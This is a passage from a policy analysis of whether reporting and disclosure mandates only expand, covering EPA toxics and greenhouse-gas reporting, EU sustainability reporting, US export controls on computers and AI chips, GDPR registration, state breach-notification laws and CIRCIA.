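The number of facilities that report has hardly changed either. EPA's *Expansion of the Toxics Release Inventory Program* gives more than 22,000 for 1988, and the total in recent years has been around 21,000, although the list of chemicals has more than doubled. Some factories closed and others used less of the listed chemicals, which offset the added industries.

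The list has also lost chemicals. Anyone may petition EPA to add or remove one, and companies have done so successfully. EPA dropped acetone in 1995. It refused to drop methyl ethyl ketone, another common solvent, but a federal appeals court ordered the removal in 2005, holding that a chemical doesn't belong on the list merely because it contributes to smog. The petition process favours growth in one respect. A state governor's request to add a chemical, but not a request to remove one, takes effect automatically if EPA neither starts a rulemaking nor explains its refusal within 180 days.

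### A cut that lasted two years

The largest attempt to shrink the inventory let more facilities use its short form. Since 1995, a facility with no more than 500 pounds of a chemical in its waste each year had usually been able to certify that fact instead of reporting detailed quantities. In December 2006, EPA raised the limit to 5,000 pounds, as long as the facility released no more than 2,000 pounds of that into the environment. It also opened the short form to some facilities that used persistent toxins but released none. The agency had considered requiring reports only every other year, but dropped the idea after objections.

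The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated that more than 3,500 facilities would no longer have to report any quantities. Twelve states sued. In March 2009, after Democrats won the presidency and enlarged their majorities in Congress, a provision in a spending act restored the old rules. The looser rules had applied to only two years of reports.

Congress went further in its defense policy act for 2020, which put 172 PFAS on the list with a threshold of 100 pounds, according to EPA's *History of the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) Program (List)*. PFAS are a large family of long-lasting chemicals used in products such as non-stick coatings and firefighting foam. The act also required EPA to add other PFAS each January if certain events had occurred in the previous year, such as EPA completing an assessment of a chemical's toxicity. By January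 2025 the list included 205 PFAS. These additions did not require a separate decision about each chemical, although EPA still influenced the pace by choosing which ones to assess.

After those 172 additions, only about 40 facilities reported any PFAS for 2020, partly because companies could ignore small concentrations in mixtures. EPA ended that exemption for PFAS from 2024. Listing chemicals by petition is slower than automatic listing. In November 2022, EPA added 12 chemicals that the Toxics Use Reduction Institute, a Massachusetts research body, had requested in a petition eight years earlier.

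### Greenhouse gases

The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program began with a sentence in a December 2007 spending act. Congress set aside at least $3.5 million for EPA to write a rule requiring reports of emissions "above appropriate thresholds in all sectors of the economy", and left the agency to decide which thresholds were appropriate.

EPA's 2009 rule generally covered facilities that emit at least 25,000 tonnes a year of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases. Because the threshold is in tonnes, inflation does not bring more facilities under the rule, and a facility could stop reporting once its emissions had stayed low enough for several years. EPA added more industries in 2010 and 2024, bringing the total to 47 source categories. According to EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025), about 8,200 facilities and suppliers report each year at a combined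 cost of $303 million, or roughly $37,000 each. Their reports cover 85 to 90 per cent of US emissions (Jenks and Dewey, *EPA Proposes to End Greenhouse Gas Reporting*, 2025).

The 2009 rule included manure on livestock farms, but this category has never reported because Congress has repeatedly barred EPA from spending money to collect the reports. The requirement stayed in the rule, so the exemption has depended on a clause in spending acts.

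In 2022 Congress imposed a charge on oil and gas companies' excess methane emissions, to be calculated from the reports they already filed. It also ordered EPA to make those reports more accurate. But in March 2025 Congress cancelled EPA's rule for collecting the charge, and that July it postponed the charge until 2034.

In September 2025, EPA proposed to suspend oil and gas reporting until 2034 and permanently end reporting for the other 46 source categories. EPA (2025) estimated savings of up to $2.4 billion. EPA treated oil and gas differently because Congress had specifically required that reporting in a 2022 amendment to the Clean Air Act. It found no statute that required reports from the other industries. The 2007 spending act had told EPA to write a rule, but the agency did not read the act as requiring it to keep the rule permanently.

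EPA's main legal argument for the repeal is that the Clean Air Act does not allow the agency to collect data continuously unless the reports are closely tied to a specific purpose in the act. Its fallback is that the act does allow this, but EPA no longer considers the information necessary. Jenks and Dewey point out that if courts accepted the main argument, future administrations would have limited power to restore a similar program. Under the fallback, a new administration could restore it by writing another rule. The main argument would therefore make the contraction hard to undo, the opposite of the ratchet toward more reporting that critics describe.

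Many of the businesses that bear the program's costs did not want EPA to abolish it. Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* summarises comments from companies that asked the agency to keep all or part of the program, in some cases because foreign governments require emissions data or because the companies want to show that their products have a small carbon footprint. Companies that claim the federal tax credit for storing carbon dioxide underground also have to report through the program. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) describes the oil and gas industry as trying to weaken methane reporting while saving the federal system. A company that already has the staff and software to report may prefer one familiar federal form to several state ones.

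EPA had not finalised the repeal by early December 2026, so the program remains in force and companies must still report. In February the agency moved the deadline for reports on 2025 emissions from March to October, and it later extended the deadline to March 10, 2027, saying that it needed time to consider the comments (EPA, 2026). The public will therefore get figures that should have been available in 2026 a year late, if at all.

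### States move the other way

While EPA was trying to withdraw, California was introducing broader duties. Two laws from 2023 apply to companies that do business in the state, wherever they are headquartered. SB 253 requires those with annual revenue above $1 billion to publish their emissions, including those of their suppliers and customers. SB 261 requires those with annual revenue above $500 million to report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change. The federal program covers only particular facilities and products, so a retailer with no large emitting facility could be exempt from it but subject to both California laws.

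California's expansion has also been delayed. In June 2026, the state's air regulator withdrew its implementing rules for revision and moved the first SB 253 deadline from August 10 to November 10. It planned only "limited changes" (Johnson, 2026, *California delays emissions reporting deadline by 3 months*). A federal appeals court had blocked enforcement of SB 261 in November 2025 while it considered a challenge by business groups.

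New York adopted a facility-level reporting rule in December 2025, partly to protect against the loss of federal data. The rule counts each gas's warming effect over 20 years, while California and the EPA use 100. The shorter period gives methane much more weight, so a gas company will report very different totals for the same emissions. Iowa and Missouri have sued to stop the rule. A New York bill modelled on SB 253 passed the state senate in February 2026 but went no further before the session ended.

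A federal repeal could also shrink some state programs. Beveridge & Diamond found that at least nine state programs rely on the federal rule in some way. New Jersey's regulation for gas utilities refers to the federal measurement methods without specifying a version, so it could become unworkable if EPA deletes them. California, Colorado and several other states adopted the methods as of a particular date, which protects their programs from later federal changes.

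### The European expansion and retreat

The EU's 2014 directive on non-financial reporting applied to listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees. They had to describe their policies, results and risks in four areas: the environment, social and employee matters, human rights, and corruption. They could choose their own reporting framework, which made the reports hard to compare.

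The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 was meant to fix this. It extended the reporting duty to all large companies, listed or not, and to most smaller listed ones. It also introduced common standards with more than 1,000 possible data points and required an outside check of the results. Companies had to apply a "double materiality" test, which covers how environmental and social problems affect the business and how the business affects people and the environment. It takes in many more subjects than the investor-focused test in American securities law.

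| Law | Who must report | Approximate number of companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 directive | Listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees | 11,700 |
| 2022 directive, as passed | All large companies and most smaller listed ones | 50,000 |
| 2026 amendments | Companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover | 5,000, though estimates vary |

The EU began cutting back its requirements before most of the newly covered companies had reported. In a 2024 report on Europe's weak competitiveness, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, called sustainability reporting a major regulatory burden. The European Commission proposed the cuts in February 2025 as part of its first "Omnibus" package, a bundle of amendments to several laws. Legislators postponed the next round of reports in April, agreed on the new thresholds in December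 and gave final approval in February 2026.

The drop from 50,000 companies to about 5,000 exaggerates how much reporting stopped. Most of the companies that filed under the 2022 directive in 2025 already had duties under the 2014 one, and the other 38,000 or so had not yet started. For them, the Omnibus cancelled a future duty, much as the SEC's climate rule failed before anyone had to comply. Listed companies with 500 to 1,000 employees did lose an existing duty, and many of them had been reporting since 2018. Some very large private companies will have to report for the first time.

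The reports will still be longer than those under the 2014 directive. In December 2025 EFRAG, the body that drafts the EU's standards, recommended cutting the number of mandatory data points by 61 per cent. That would leave hundreds, whereas the 2014 directive asked for general descriptions. Legislators also required the Commission to consider whether to widen coverage again.

### Which changes were easiest to reverse

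Expansions that had not yet taken effect were the easiest to undo. The EU passed a very large expansion and cancelled most of it within about three years. Companies that had not started reporting stood to save a lot if it was cancelled, and nobody yet relied on their data. By contrast, when EPA tried to end a program that had run for 15 years, states and many of the reporting companies resisted.

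Among reporting duties already in effect, those that rest only on an agency rule are the most vulnerable to repeal. A new administration could propose to delete 46 source categories in one document, while the oil and gas duty had some protection because Congress had written it into a statute. Cuts made by agency rule are vulnerable too, and the 2006 rule lasted only two years. But many agency rules last. Apart from a few individual deletions, the chemicals and industries that EPA added to the toxics inventory in the 1990s have remained there through several administrations that favoured deregulation.

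A petition doesn't make the resulting change harder to undo, since EPA still has to write a rule and can later amend it. Automatic listing is probably the hardest to stop, because the PFAS list grows unless opponents get Congress to pass a new law.

### How well the ratchet claim fits

The toxics inventory fits the claim that reporting mandates expand well, at least in what must be reported. The greenhouse gas program also grew until 2024, and its legal scope has not yet shrunk. In Europe, fewer companies must now report than under the 2014 directive, but each must report much more.

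The evidence on whether mandates expand more than they contract is more divided. The table for the toxics inventory lists ten expansions and two contractions, and Congress reversed the larger contraction. The table omits changes to single chemicals, including some removals, but adding them would not change the overall pattern. The EU's Omnibus is strong evidence against that pattern, because the same institutions that had widened the mandate cut it back by statute without waiting for it to fail. It is too early to know whether that cut will last.

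None of the three programs has moved far from its original purpose. The toxics inventory was created because of an accident, but it covered routine pollution from the start, so its later growth still served the aim of telling the public about toxic releases. Officials did find new uses for greenhouse gas data, including tax credits and the methane charge, and a company that feared in 2009 that its reports would later cost it money would have been partly right. But these uses all concern greenhouse gases, and Congress ordered the reports when it was considering how to regulate those gases. The EU's mandate covers a wide range of subjects, from water use to bribery, but the 2014 directive already included most of them.

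## Have export controls on technology only grown?

Export controls restrict what companies may send abroad, usually to keep military technology from hostile governments. In the United States, the Commerce Department runs the controls on dual-use goods, such as fast computers and advanced chips, which have both civilian and military uses. These controls have shrunk as well as grown. The Western allies cut their shared list of controlled goods heavily around 1990, and over the next two decades the United States loosened its rules on computers and encryption. A large expansion, aimed mostly at China, began in 2018.

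An exporter first looks for its product on the Commerce Control List, which describes goods by technical limits such as a laser's power or a computer's speed. It then checks the destination, because the Commerce Department groups countries by the risk they pose. The product and destination together determine whether the sale needs a licence. If it does, a licence exception may still let the exporter ship without one, often on condition that it notifies the department beforehand or reports afterwards. In 1999, requirements for fast computers ranged from record-keeping for sales to close allies to a virtual embargo on countries such as Iran and Libya, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group.

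Reporting is therefore often a condition of exporting without a licence, so reporting can increase when the government loosens licensing. Someone who counted only reports would mistake some deregulation for growth in export controls.

| Period | Change | Licensing | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1991 | Western allies shorten their Cold War list | Down | Little change |
| 1998 | Advance notice for exports of fast computers | Up, because agencies could object | Up |
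| 2000 | Most encryption no longer needs individual licences | Down | Up |
| 2000–2006 | Higher computer thresholds, then a new formula | Down | Down |
| 2010–2021 | Fewer reviews and reports for encryption | Down | Down |
| 2022–2023 | Controls on advanced chips | Up | Up |
| January 2025 | Worldwide chip rule | Up on paper | Up on paper |
| January 2026 | Easier licences for some chips to China | Down | Up |
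| November 2026 | Licences for chips that Chinese companies use remotely | Up | Mainly a licensing change |

Export controls are weak evidence about how often pure reporting requirements expand. A company loses a sale when it is refused a licence, so exporters lobby harder than they would over a reporting requirement. The reports also go to officials in confidence, so the public doesn't come to depend on them. But export controls show what happens when a government writes a technical threshold into law and the technology keeps improving.

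### Advance notice for fast computers

In the 1990s the US government measured computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. From 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 had 50 countries of military or proliferation concern, including China, Russia, India and Israel. A company needed a licence to sell a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a military buyer there, or above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer. The company decided for itself whether the buyer was military or civilian.

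In 1997 exporters sent several computers without a licence to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* (1999) explains that Congress worried exporters did not know enough about their customers. That November, Congress required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. Commerce had 24 hours to pass the notice to the other agencies involved, including the Defense, Energy and State departments. If any agency objected in writing within ten days, the exporter needed a licence.

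The rule required companies to give notice of planned exports and let agencies block them. To give notice, an exporter had to fill in nearly all of the licence application form. GAO found that companies filed 938 notices between February 1998 and March 1999. Agencies allowed 828 of the exports and objected to 101. Commerce later approved 16 of those 101, denied six and returned 79 without a decision, which in effect blocked those exports.

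The law also required Commerce to check every such computer after delivery. It checked 104 of the 390 exported in the first year. Of the rest, 187 were in China, which had not allowed these checks before June 1998. According to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Report* (1999), exports had risen more than expected, so a fixed threshold was already creating more work than planned.

The president could change the threshold, but only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. The report had to cover whether other countries sold such computers, all potential military uses of the computers, and the effect on national security.

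| Threshold | Report to Congress | In force | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 MTOPS | None (set by the 1997 statute) | February 1998 | None |
| 6,500 MTOPS | July 1999 | January 2000 | 6 months |
| 12,500 MTOPS | February 2000 | August 2000 | 6 months |
| 28,000 MTOPS | August 2000 | February 2001 | 6 months |
| 85,000 MTOPS | January 2001 | Early 2001 | About 2 months |
| 190,000 MTOPS | December 2001 | March 2002 | About 2 months |
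| 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new unit) | February 2006 | April 2006 | Under 3 months |
| 70 weighted teraflops, up from 29 | January 2023 | March 2023 | 2 months |

Congress shortened the waits by cutting the required period to 60 days in October 2000. Further raises followed between 2006 and 2023, including one that the president reported to Congress in June 2016, according to the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016).

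The third increase ended the notice requirement in practice, after about three years. In August 2000 the government raised the licence threshold for all Tier 3 buyers to 28,000 MTOPS, and the notice threshold rose to the same figure the following February. From then on, any computer fast enough to require notice needed a licence anyway, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000). Exporters still had to report after shipping computers above the threshold.

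The law remained in force, however. In May 2003 the House of Representatives rejected its repeal by 217 votes to 207, and the 2023 raise was still subject to a 60-day wait. The statute also made it easier to add countries to its list than to remove them. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, the president could add a country at once, but removing one took 120 days, and China and Russia could not be removed because they were nuclear powers outside NATO.

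### How quickly ordinary computers caught up

In early 2001 the Pentium III, a common personal computer chip, ran at 930 to 2,630 MTOPS, according to Intel figures in the Arms Control Association's *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations*. By 2004 most new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). That was at least three times the 2,000 MTOPS at which the 1997 law required notice. If the threshold had stayed there, a rule about supercomputers would have covered nearly every new office computer within seven years.

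The top of the range rose about 4.6-fold in a little over three years, so speeds doubled roughly every 18 months. If that pace continued, one could estimate how long a threshold would stay above ordinary machines:

$$\text{years} \approx 1.5 \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{threshold}}{\text{speed of a fast ordinary computer today}}\right)$$

The early 2001 threshold of 28,000 is about 10.6 times 2,630, which gives roughly five years. The 190,000 threshold gives a little over nine. Two observations are a weak basis for a growth rate, but under any steady doubling, even raising the threshold tenfold adds only a few years, about five at this pace.

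Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer released in 1999, exceeded the export-control threshold. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* reports that Apple could not freely export it to about 50 countries until the threshold rose in January 2000. But "ban" is too strong, because the rules required a notice and a ten-day wait for most civilian buyers, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999). The episode shows how easily people confuse a reporting requirement with a prohibition, especially when a company can use the confusion in its marketing.

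Officials also forgot some thresholds. They "repeatedly overlooked" a 500 MTOPS threshold in a rule for reviewing licence applications while they raised the main one, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). Another control, aimed at countries the US accused of supporting terrorism, began at 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386, a chip from the 1980s. In 2006 the agency converted this threshold to the new unit without changing its level.

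### Why the government changed the unit

Raising the threshold did not stop buyers from linking many slow computers together. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reported clusters of uncontrolled computers running at about 70,000 MTOPS, when a single machine needed a licence above 28,000. Experts disagreed about how much this mattered. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were easier to build than to run, and a Defense Department analysis in 2001 concluded that they could not match a single high-performance machine.

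MTOPS was also a poor measure of the computers that worried the government most. It counted simple operations that cheap chips performed for video and sound, so it could overstate a machine's scientific computing power by up to a factor of two. It also did not distinguish ordinary processors from vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers and suit some military calculations better.

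In 2006 the government adopted a new measure, weighted teraflops, which counts only high-precision arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second. It multiplies a computer's peak speed by 0.9 for vector processors and by 0.3 for others. The threshold was 0.75, so a vector machine needed a licence if its peak speed exceeded about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and other machines needed one above 2.5 trillion.

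The change of unit also narrowed the controls. Commerce had licensed 29 computers for Tier 3 countries between the 2002 threshold increase and the end of 2005. Under the new threshold, 28 of them would not have needed a licence, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006). The Defense Department replied that many of these computers were already becoming obsolete. GAO answered that computers obsolete for the US military might still be useful to another country's military.

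If anything, the government loosened the computer rules faster than its evidence justified. To support raising the limit in 2002, the president's report named ten companies that would soon be selling computers at the new limit. GAO contacted them for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only one was making such a machine. Officials had relied largely on what the industry told them, and the request for a higher limit had come from a trade group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that disclosure rules grow because the people who bear the costs are anonymous. That is consistent with the loosening of the computer rules, whose costs fell on large companies with a lobby.

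Some increases in the threshold, though, mostly kept the rule from covering more computers as computers became faster, rather than truly narrowing it. When the threshold went from 29 to 70 in 2023, the agency expected no change in the number of licence applications, because computers had become faster too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) says the allies chose the figure to leave room for a few years' growth.

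### Two larger retreats

Export controls shrank most at the end of the Cold War. From 1949 the United States and its allies had coordinated their controls through CoCom, a committee in Paris that decided which goods members could sell to the Soviet bloc. In June 1990 they agreed to drop about 30 of the 116 categories on its industrial list, and in 1991 they replaced the rest with a much shorter "core list". CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has a common list, but each country decides what to license, and members can no longer veto one another's sales.

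The allies have continued to remove items one at a time. In the 2023 update, the US agency dropped certain silicone fluids because countries outside the arrangement could now make them. It also dropped technical data on four manufacturing processes that had spread to products such as golf clubs. In the same update, the agency added two explosives to one of its lists.

The United States dropped most of its licensing rules for encryption exports but kept many of the reporting requirements. Until the end of 1996, the US government treated most strong encryption as a munition, so a software company needed a State Department licence to export it, under the same system as an arms manufacturer. President Clinton then transferred control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department. In January 2000, the department let companies export most encryption products of any strength to non-government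 customers after a single technical review. Companies had to report their sales of many of these products twice a year. Programmers who published encryption code for anyone to use only had to send the government a copy or a link.

The department took much longer to reduce these reports. In 2010 it replaced the technical review for many common products with a registration and an annual list of what a company exported. It abolished the registration in 2016. In 2021 it dropped the notice requirement for most published code and the annual reporting requirement for many mass-market products. Companies still have to report sales of some more sensitive equipment.

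Reporting duties for computers shrank much faster than those for encryption, probably because of how they were written. After Congress tied post-shipment checks to the adjustable threshold in 1999, each increase in the threshold also reduced the number of computers that had to be reported. Most encryption reports had no such threshold, so officials had to remove each requirement separately. Software companies also had less reason to push for its removal once they no longer needed a licence for most sales.

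### The expansion since 2018

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave the controls a permanent legal basis. Presidents had maintained them for years under emergency powers because the previous statute had lapsed. The act also required the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that might need controls. The Commerce Department placed controls on four of these in August 2022.

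The major expansion came in October 2022, when Commerce began to require licences for sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, responded with versions for China that exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 Commerce dropped the data-speed test, covered more chips and extended the licence requirement to sales to many more countries.

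This resembles the lowered threshold in Ball's scenario, but here the agency was responding to products designed to fall just outside the rule. The 2023 rules also revived advance notice for some less powerful chips, which exporters could ship without a licence if they notified Commerce and the department did not object within 25 days.

Since November 2023 the rules have also applied to companies with headquarters in China, wherever their offices are. Commerce restated this in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence even for some ordinary American goods. It has gained well over a thousand names since 2018, many of them Chinese or Russian.

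Like the SEC's climate rule, the most ambitious expansion of export controls failed before it took full effect. In January 2025 Commerce issued the AI diffusion rule, which required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exceptions for trusted countries and companies. It also extended controls to the weights of the most advanced AI models, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. One exception, for the United States and 18 close partners, required Commerce to receive the buyer's certification before very large shipments (JD Supra). Exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of the rule (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). In May, under a new president, Commerce said it would not enforce the new requirements, although the 2023 rules stayed in force (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*).

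In January 2026 Commerce made it easier to get licences to sell certain chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, but asked applicants for much more information. They must describe how the buyer will prevent unauthorised remote use, and list intended remote users in China and several other countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* adds that they must describe the site's physical security. The government also asked exporters for more information when it loosened encryption controls in 2000.

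Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres abroad without the chips entering China. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Export controls had mostly concerned where a chip went and who received it, but for these data centres they now also depend on who uses the chip remotely.

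### A wider purpose or a different threat?

Most of the changes since 1990 fit changes in the threat, and a list that grows along with the danger it addresses is not evidence of mission creep. The allies cut their list as the Soviet bloc collapsed, and the United States expanded its controls when it came to see China as a military rival and advanced chips as a source of military power. The 2023 and 2026 rules mostly closed gaps that let Chinese companies get the same computing power in other ways.

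But the goal has also become more ambitious. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead of rivals was no longer enough, and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in some technologies. Officials have less reason to lift controls under this goal than when they aimed to stay ahead by a fixed margin, which let them free older products as newer ones appeared, as they did with computers.

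Some uses of the controls go beyond military risk. Since 2019 the government has put Chinese companies on the Entity List for helping to repress Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. When President Trump agreed to H200 sales, he said the government would receive 25% of the revenue. In June 2026 Commerce used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models. The computer notices of 1998 and 1999 provide a small precedent. Under official guidance, agencies were to object if a computer might reach a military or weapons programme, but the State Department also objected to two sales to Chinese public security bodies, partly over human rights. State disagreed with Commerce's view that objections on human rights grounds were not allowed.

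These cases only weakly support the claim that mandates drift from their purpose, because the controls had a broad purpose from the start. The law has long allowed controls for foreign policy as well as national security, and foreign policy can include human rights and much else. Raising revenue is harder to count as either. Outsiders also have trouble judging whether a particular control matches a real threat, since much of the evidence is secret. Congress tried to require a public explanation for each change to the computer threshold, and GAO repeatedly found that the executive branch had not provided an adequate one.

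## Have data-protection reporting duties only grown?

Data-protection law provides one of the clearest examples of a government abolishing a reporting mandate. For decades, many European organisations had to tell a regulator what personal data they processed, until the European Union ended this general duty in 2018. Over much the same period, duties to report data breaches spread across the United States and then Europe, and they are still growing in most places.

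### The end of registration

The UK's Data Protection Act 1984 required most organisations that held personal data on computers to register with a new official, the Data Protection Registrar. Each entry described the data, where it came from, what the organisation used it for and who might receive it. Anyone could consult the register. Holding data without an entry was a crime, and the Registrar could refuse an application or remove an organisation from the register, so registration worked partly like a licence.

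The EU's 1995 data protection directive applied a similar system across its member states. Article 18 required organisations to notify the national regulator before they began any automated processing of personal data. Under Article 19, the notice had to include the purposes, the kinds of people and data involved, the recipients, any planned transfers outside the EU and a general description of security. The duty was designed when computers were fairly rare, and as they spread, it came to apply to almost every employer.

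Regulators learned little from these notifications. Organisations described their work in broad standard phrases, such as "staff administration", that did not show whether they handled the data lawfully or kept it safe. Regulators had too few staff to check so many entries, and an organisation that planned to misuse data was unlikely to report it. RAND Europe, a research institute, reviewed the directive for the UK regulator in 2009 and called its transparency measures, including notification, "inconsistent and ineffective".

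Governments began to narrow the duty long before they abolished it. The directive let them exempt low-risk processing and organisations that appointed an independent data protection official, an option Germany used widely. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and applied from May 2018, dropped the general duty. Its preamble says that notification "did not in all cases contribute to improving the protection of personal data". The European Commission had estimated that ending it would save businesses about €130 million a year.

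### Contraction or substitution?

The GDPR made organisations keep evidence of what they do instead of sending it to a regulator. Article 30 requires an internal record of data processing. This record contains much the same information as the old notice, and the regulator can ask to see it. Before starting a high-risk project, such as large-scale monitoring of a public place, an organisation must write an impact assessment. It has to consult the regulator only if the risk would remain high despite its precautions.

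The GDPR also made breach reporting a general duty. EU law had previously required it only of telecoms and internet providers. An organisation must notify the regulator of a personal data breach within 72 hours of discovering it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights or freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected.

The end of registration reduced what regulators and the public receive, because they no longer get a description of every organisation's processing. For organisations, it largely replaced one duty with another. They still have to write the description and keep it up to date, and they may have to write an impact assessment too. Failing to do so can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Organisations with fewer than 250 employees are exempt from keeping records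 only if their processing is occasional, and any firm with a payroll processes personal data every month.

A smaller register also replaced the old one. Organisations that must appoint a data protection officer have to give the regulator that person's contact details. The International Association of Privacy Professionals estimated that about 500,000 organisations had done so within a year.

The EU once required nearly everyone to file a notice with the government, but under the GDPR organisations file one only when something goes wrong. The €130 million saving was real, but it is a poor measure of how the GDPR changed the total workload.

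### Fifty breach laws in sixteen years

In April 2002 a hacker broke into a California state data centre that held payroll records on about 265,000 state employees, including legislators. The state took weeks to tell the employees. That year California passed the first American law requiring organisations to tell people when their data had been breached, and it took effect in July 2003.

At first, a business or state agency had to notify a Californian only if an unauthorised person had acquired their name together with an unencrypted Social Security number, driver's licence number, or account number with its access code. A thief could use these details to take someone's money or borrow in their name, and a warning gave the victim time to watch for this.

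Other states followed after a second scandal. In early 2005 ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal data, revealed that fraudsters posing as customers had obtained records on about 145,000 people. It first notified only Californians, because only California required it to. More than 20 other states passed breach laws that year, much as Ben-Shahar and Schneider's account of "trouble stories" would predict. By 2010, 46 states had breach laws. Kentucky followed in 2014, New Mexico in 2017, and South Dakota and Alabama in 2018. The National Conference of State Legislatures lists a breach law for every state.

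California meanwhile kept adding to its own law.

| In force from | What California added |
|---|---|
| 2008 | Medical and health-insurance information |
| 2012 | A copy to the attorney general if a breach affects more than 500 residents |
| 2014 | Usernames and email addresses with their passwords |
| 2016 | Data from automatic licence-plate readers |
| 2020 | Biometric data, passport numbers and tax numbers |
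| 2022 | Genetic data |
| 2026 | A general deadline of 30 days for telling the people affected |

Most of these amendments lengthened the list of data that triggers a notice, so organisations must report more often, but the amendments didn't change which organisations the law covers. The consequences of a breach also grew. Since 2020, Californians have been able to sue some companies for $100 to $750 per person if poor security exposed their data, and they can learn from a breach notice that they may have a case.

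Other states also expanded their breach-notification duties. Most early laws required notice without unreasonable delay, but about 20 states now set a deadline, usually between 30 and 60 days. Florida shortened its deadline from 45 days to 30 in 2014. More than 30 states also require organisations to notify the attorney general or another official, whereas California's original law required notice only to the people affected.

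Some states adopted narrower laws than California's. Many don't require an organisation to report a breach if it investigates and concludes that harm is unlikely, an exception California does not allow. Georgia's 2005 law covered data brokers and later public bodies, but two decades on it still left out ordinary businesses. Tennessee dropped its exemption for encrypted data in 2016 and restored it the next year. These are modest exceptions to a strong upward trend. A single federal law overriding the state ones was the change most likely to have reversed that trend, but Congress has considered one many times and never passed it.

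### CIRCIA's long wait

Congress did pass a reporting law for attacks on critical infrastructure. In May 2021 criminals attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the US East Coast, and the company shut its pipeline for several days. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), signed in March 2022, requires an organisation to report a serious cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

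Congress set those deadlines itself but largely left CISA to define which incidents must be reported and which organisations in the 16 critical infrastructure sectors must report them. It limited the duty to "substantial" incidents and listed some minimum criteria.

The agency chose broad definitions. Its April 2024 proposal covered any organisation in those sectors that was too large to count as a small business, plus smaller ones that met sector-specific criteria (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*). An incident could be reportable even if it affected no critical system. A large hotel chain, for instance, belongs to the "commercial facilities" sector, so it might have to report an attack on its booking system.

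CISA estimated that its proposed reporting rule would affect 316,244 organisations, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. The agency expected only about 210,000 reports through 2033, or fewer than one per organisation. Most of the cost of such a rule comes from preparing to report, since every covered organisation has to learn the rule and get ready to meet a 72-hour deadline, even if it never has an incident.

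Companies objected to the number of organisations covered and to the sensitive information they would have to hand over. They also warned that the definition of an incident would flood CISA with reports of minor events, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*. Members of Congress complained too. Andrew Garbarino, a Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, said the proposal went beyond what Congress had intended.

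Another objection was duplication. Listed companies already had to disclose material cyber incidents to investors under the SEC's 2023 rule, and hospitals and banks had their own duties. CIRCIA excuses an organisation from reporting to CISA if it has already sent substantially similar information to another federal agency on a similar timetable and the two agencies have agreed to share it. But Fein and colleagues note that the proposal did not identify any existing requirement that would qualify. In September 2026 Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told reporters that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026).

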